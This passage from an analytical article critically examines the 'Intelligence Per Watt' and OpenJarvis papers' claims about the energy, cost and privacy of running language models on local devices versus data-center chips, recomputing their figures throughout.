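The 5.9 comes from data-center chips. The paper's appendix lists NVIDIA's A100, H100, H200 and L40S for the energy trend, although a chart caption in an earlier version credits the 5.9 to "better local accelerators". The 18-fold figure is therefore not evidence of progress in consumer hardware.

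The chips' specifications also make it hard to explain. The H200 has 3.1 times the memory bandwidth of the A100 and 1.75 times its rated power. If the two drew equal power while serving one user, the H200 would use about 3.1 times less energy for the same answer. If their power draw were proportional to their ratings, it would use about 1.8 times less. Better software, lower precision or a comparison with the slower L40S might explain the rest. The 16 months are the period covered by the paper's snapshots, not the age of the chips, since the A100 dates from 2020.

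The model factor is 3.1 both per watt over two years and per joule over 16 months. The per-watt factor is the ratio of two accuracies, but the per-joule factor should also reflect how quickly each model answers, so there is no obvious reason for them to match.

### Comparison with other trends

A 1.7-fold hardware gain in two years is ordinary. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 2.6 years, which matches Koomey's figure for computers after 2000 and is slightly slower than the two-year doubling Epoch AI found for AI chips. The reported 5.9-fold per-joule gain over 16 months is far above the 1.6-fold or so that Epoch AI's trend would give. But Epoch AI counts a chip's peak calculations, and a chip serving one user spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the two rates need not match.

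The ten-month doubling time thus comes more from accuracy gains than from better chips, and it can't last, because accuracy can't pass 100%. Even with a perfect model, repeating the 5.3-fold gain would require power to fall by a factor of 3.8, from 171 watts to about 45. Accuracy gains near 100% also raise IPW very little. A model that improves from 90% to 95% makes half as many mistakes, but at the same power its IPW rises by less than 6%.

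How much a model appears to improve also depends on how low the first score was. Between April 2024 and August 2025, the best local model's score rose from 28.0% to 78.2% on chat (a factor of 2.8) and from 48.7% to 80.9% on reasoning (a factor of 1.7), so a different mix of queries would have produced a different model gain. Harder tests leave more room for growth. The best laptop model's score on the Artificial Analysis index more than quadrupled between May 2024 and May 2026, while accuracy in the IPW series, which started at 48.7% in 2024, could at most have doubled.

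Newer measurements provide some of the data a 2026 entry in the series would need. Users of oMLX, a program for running models on Macs, recorded GPT-OSS-120B generating 75.0 tokens a second on the M4 Max and 79.7 on the M5 Max with a short context. The M5 Max read prompts almost twice as fast at a context of 4,000 tokens. These speed gains would affect IPW only if the power draw also changed, because the model and its accuracy are the same.

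Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* measured energy instead of power for this reason. It gave GPT-OSS-120B a fixed task with a long context and recorded the watt-hours each computer used. The M4 Max used less energy than AMD's Strix Halo but more than NVIDIA's GB10. The GB10 generated text more slowly than the M4 Max but finished well ahead of it because it processed the prompt much faster.

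## Local chips, data centers and the case for moving inference

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran identical models on Apple's M4 Max and on two data-center chips, one query at a time. Both data-center chips were more efficient:

| Chip | IPW compared with the M4 Max | IPJ compared with the M4 Max |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 1.4 times higher | 1.6 to 2.3 times higher |
| SambaNova SN40L | 1.8 times higher | 6.5 to 7.4 times higher |

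The paper attributes the data-center chips' lead in intelligence per watt to memory bandwidth and to circuits designed for the arithmetic in language models. The lead is larger per joule because those chips also answer faster.

Bandwidth can't be the whole explanation, though. Dividing energy by power gives a time per query for Qwen3-8B of about 43 seconds on the M4 Max and 26 seconds on the B200. The B200 has 15 times the bandwidth but was only 1.6 times faster. The SN40L, with a fifth of the B200's bandwidth, ran Qwen3-32B three times faster than the B200. Perhaps the software made poor use of the B200 when running only one query at a time.

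The 1.4-fold gap in IPW is also doubtful. Each model had the same accuracy on both chips, so the gap is the ratio of their power draws, about 352 watts for the M4 Max and 253 for the B200. If the M4 Max drew no more than 181 watts, the estimated maximum for the whole computer, it would have the higher IPW, and the B200's lead per joule on Qwen3-8B would shrink from 2.3-fold to 1.2-fold.

Saad-Falcon and Narayan have given conflicting advice about which models suit local chips. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026) recommends dense models for personal devices, because a single user leaves most of a mixture-of-experts model idle. *Intelligence Per Watt* recommends mixture-of-experts models for devices with plenty of memory. The measurements favor mixture-of-experts models. On the M4 Max, the mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS-120B had a higher IPJ than the dense Qwen3-32B, and its idle experts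 take up memory but not bandwidth.

### Batching

Running one query at a time is realistic for a laptop but not for a data center. With a batch of 64, a chip can read a dense model's parameters once and use them to produce the next token of all 64 answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect on the B200. In the table, the energy figures for the M4 Max and for GPT-OSS-120B come from dividing accuracy by IPJ:

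| Energy per query | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| M4 Max, one query at a time | 15,100 J | 16,900 J |
| B200, one query at a time | 6,449 J | 10,600 J |
| B200, batch of 64 | 548 J | 540 J |

The same model uses about 28 to 31 times more energy per query on the M4 Max than on a busy B200. Batching raised the B200's power from 255 to 883 watts but let it process about 40 times as many queries in the same time. Each user would wait about 40 seconds for an answer instead of 25.

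These figures leave out a data center's other equipment and cooling. In a breakdown Google published in 2025 for its Gemini apps, AI chips accounted for 58% of the energy per prompt. Applying that share to the B200 raises its 548 joules to about 945. Lowering the M4 Max's power to 181 watts cuts its 15,100 joules to about 7,800. With both corrections, the Mac still uses about eight times as much energy as the B200. The B200's advantage would be smaller in a data center that can't keep its batches full.

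### Energy on agent tasks

For agent tasks, Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared the M4 Max with a server containing eight NVIDIA H100 chips:

| Test and model | Energy per query, M4 Max | Energy per query, server |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 | 15,740 J | 7,310 J |
| GAIA, Qwen3-30B | 3,280 J | 1,000 J |
| TerminalBench 2, MiniMax-M2.5 | 6,580 J | 2,300 J |
| TerminalBench 2, GPT-OSS-120B | 8,440 J | 3,080 J |

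The Mac scored 2.5 to 4.4 times higher per watt because it drew far less power than eight data-center chips. But it took about 11 times as long, so it used two to three times as much energy.

A "query" here is probably one call to the model, not a whole task, because the server averaged 2 to 3 seconds per query on TerminalBench 2, too short for a multi-step command-line task. If so, a complete task would use many times the energy in the table.

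### The routing simulation

Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that routing more than makes up for the lower efficiency of local chips. They simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries. Four small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B) ran on M4 Max computers, and the much larger Qwen3-235B ran on H200 chips in a data center. They compared three routers with a system that sent every query to Qwen3-235B:

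| Router | Energy saved | Computation saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 80% accurate | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% accurate | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The savings in the last two rows are the oracle's savings multiplied by 0.8 and 0.6, to within about 0.3 points, because the authors assume that a query goes to Qwen3-235B whenever the router fails to find the right local model. Each mistake wastes some energy but never produces a wrong local answer, so they report no loss of quality.

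Real routers also make the opposite mistake of sending a hard query to a small model. In the simulation, 19.3% of queries were too hard for the local models. A router that misrouted a fifth of those would send about 4% of all queries to a model that couldn't answer them. The system could check each local answer and pass failures to the cloud, but the checks and failed attempts would use extra energy.

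The oracle's energy saving is itself hard to believe. It sends 80.7% of queries to local models. If every query uses the same energy in the cloud, then:

energy saved = share moved × (1 − local energy ÷ cloud energy)

0.804 = 0.807 × (1 − 0.004)

A local query would have to use about 0.4% as much energy as a cloud query. If a local query uses 15,100 joules, a cloud query would use about 4 million joules, enough to run an H200 at its full rated power for more than an hour and a half. The lowest reported figure for the M4 Max is 840 joules, for Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, which would still put a cloud query at about 226,000 joules.

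In their agent tests on GAIA, however, the much smaller Qwen3-30B used more energy per query on the Mac (3,280 joules) than Qwen3-235B used on the server (1,180 joules). This comparison is weak because the large model gave quick answers and got only 5.5% of the tasks right, but the result is far from a 270-fold advantage for the Mac. The simulation probably counted little or none of the energy used by local devices. If so, the 80.4% is roughly the reduction in the data center's energy use, not in total energy use.

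The paper also describes its baseline inconsistently. The first version gives a batch size of one for the whole study, while the later version says that the simulated cloud ran batches of 16. Batching on that scale should greatly reduce the energy per cloud query and therefore the savings, yet every percentage is identical in the two versions. The authors may have used batches of 16 from the start without saying so.

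The 73.8% cost saving is based on prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for cloud models, for both the small models and the large one. The paper lists GPT-OSS-20B at $0.14 per million output tokens and Qwen3-235B at $0.88. The figure is therefore closer to what a company would save by using smaller models in the cloud than to what it would save by running them locally.

Saad-Falcon and Narayan acknowledge that local chips are less efficient per query and say that the savings come mainly from sending easier queries to local models. But a data center can run the same small models, and the batching results suggest that it would use far less energy than personal devices. The simulation therefore supports using small models more strongly than it supports running them at home.

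### Comparison with Google's figures

Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, in May 2025. This figure includes processors, idle machines and cooling as well as AI chips. It is close to the 840 joules for the 4-bit Qwen3-4B on the M4 Max, but that model answered only 44.5% of its test questions correctly. The 16-bit Qwen3-8B used 17 times as much energy as Google's median prompt.

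The energy GPT-OSS-120B uses per token can be roughly estimated without the study's power readings. oMLX users recorded 75 tokens a second on the M4 Max, and the whole computer draws 145 to 179 watts, so each token takes about 1.9 to 2.4 joules. Google's 864 joules would therefore be enough for an answer of roughly 360 to 450 tokens, not counting the energy needed to read the prompt.

A good local model and a cloud service may use similar amounts of energy for a short answer. The comparison is loose because Google did not publish the length of its median answer, and a median is a poor guide to the energy used by long reasoning tasks. Even so, the comparison shows that an ordinary cloud query does not use hundreds of times more energy than a local one.

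### OpenJarvis

In May 2026, the same research group released software for running a personal AI assistant on a user's own devices. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) first replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with the small Qwen3.5-9B in two popular assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Scores fell by 25 to 39 points on two sets of agent tasks. The researchers attributed part of the drop to prompts, tool descriptions and settings that the assistants' developers had written for large cloud models.

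OpenJarvis lets a cloud model read records of a local model's failures and propose changes to the local model's prompts, tools, settings or weights. The software keeps a change only if it fixes the targeted failures and makes other results no more than slightly worse. After this tuning, the assistant runs without the cloud model. Qwen3.5-9B's average over eight benchmarks rose from 67.4% to 82.3%, compared with 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks, because the examples used to decide which changes to keep came partly from the same benchmarks.

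The claims about cost and energy are weaker. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that OpenJarvis reduces the cost per query about 800-fold, from $0.009 for Claude Opus 4.6, but this counts only fees for cloud services. They also report that Qwen3.5-122B on an M4 Max uses 10,834 joules for a query with 32,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens. That is $0.0005 of electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, and including it would reduce the advantage to about 18-fold. However, a query of that length would cost about $0.26 with Claude Opus 4.6, not $0.009, at Anthropic's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

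OpenJarvis reports measuring local energy with the chip makers' tools, but its published figures look calculated because they vary less than real measurements would. Dividing energy by time gives the same power for every model on a given machine: 112 watts on the M4 Max, 96 on AMD's Ryzen AI Max and 480 on NVIDIA's RTX 6000 Pro. For the RTX 6000 Pro and AMD's Radeon RX 9070 XT, the result is exactly 80% of the card's rated maximum. On most of the machines, the time to read a prompt is also almost perfectly proportional to the model's number of active parameters.

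One paper estimated cloud energy use instead of measuring it. Its introduction states that cloud assistants use "orders of magnitude more energy per token than local execution" and cites *Intelligence Per Watt* for this, but *Intelligence Per Watt* found the opposite when it compared identical models.

There is little evidence that inference is moving to personal devices. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that personal assistants still send nearly every query to the cloud. The Scaling Intelligence Lab, one of the Stanford groups behind OpenJarvis, describes the local part of most such projects as a thin layer around a model in a data center. Ollama, which makes software for running local models, describes the same situation in its announcement *OpenJarvis* (2026).

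But interest is growing. Saad-Falcon and Narayan report that Ollama, AMD and Docker have adopted Minions, their earlier method for dividing work between local and cloud models, and that developers have taken to Apple's Mac Mini for local AI. These examples don't show what share of queries runs locally.

### Effects on data centers and households

Saad-Falcon and colleagues present local inference as a way to relieve pressure on data centers, and cite a forecast that AI in the United States could need more than 50 gigawatts by 2030. Single-turn chats are probably a small part of that. At 864 joules each, Google's figure for the median prompt, a billion prompts a day would draw an average of 10 megawatts, or 0.02% of the forecast. The mean prompt may use several times more than the median, but moving ordinary chats to local devices would still avoid little data center construction. A large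 effect would require moving agents, long reasoning tasks or other heavy workloads, and local models are weaker at many of these.

Moving queries would also shift electricity use to homes. At 15,100 joules each, a billion local queries a day would draw an average of 175 megawatts, compared with about 6 megawatts for the same model on B200s with full batches. Spread over millions of homes, this load would need no new high-voltage connection, but neighborhood grids would have to carry it, perhaps during the evening peak. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list strain on household grids as a caveat.

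They also warn of a rebound, in which cheaper AI leads people to use more of it. OpenJarvis includes agents that run continuously, watching for new messages or research papers. A Mac working at 145 watts all day would use 3.5 kilowatt-hours, about 12% of an average American household's daily electricity use. An agent that is idle most of the time would use much less.

Local AI adds a hardware cost only for people who don't already own a suitable machine. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list April 2026 prices from $599 for a Radeon graphics card to $8,900 for an RTX 6000 Pro, with a 128-gigabyte Mac Studio at $3,499. At their figure of $0.009 per cloud query, someone sending 100 queries a day would need more than ten years to recover the price of the Mac, compared with four and a half months at $0.26 per query. Buying hardware can therefore pay off for people who send long documents to expensive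 models, but hardly for those who ask short questions.

For society as a whole, shared hardware is much cheaper. A B200 running Qwen3-8B in batches of 64 could answer about 139,000 queries a day, enough for 1,400 people sending 100 each. Buying each of them a new Mac Studio would cost $4.9 million in total, while a B200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Even if the B200 were busy only a quarter of the time, it would do the work of about 350 Macs. Those 350 Macs would contain 45 terabytes of memory, compared with 192 gigabytes on the B200, so high memory prices in 2026 weaken the case for buying new machines for local AI. Using spare capacity on computers that people bought for other reasons avoids most of this cost.

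Privacy and offline use are stronger reasons to run models locally, and they don't depend on the energy figures. A local model can work on someone's email or medical records without sending them to another company, and it keeps working when the network fails. OpenJarvis weakens the privacy protection in some cases. Web searches and connected services still send data out, and tuning sends records of past use to a cloud model after software has removed sensitive details. Users can exclude records from tuning or use a larger local model instead, though the paper did not test how well that works.

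The same privacy makes misuse harder to detect. A cloud provider can look for signs of fraud or weapons research, block an account and change its safeguards for everyone at once. It can't do this for a model running on someone else's computer. Moving ordinary users to local models would not help determined criminals much, since they can already download the same models, but providers would see fewer casual attempts at misuse. OpenJarvis has filters for malicious instructions and leaks of personal data, but these mainly protect the user. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that people could still use the software to send spam or manipulate others.
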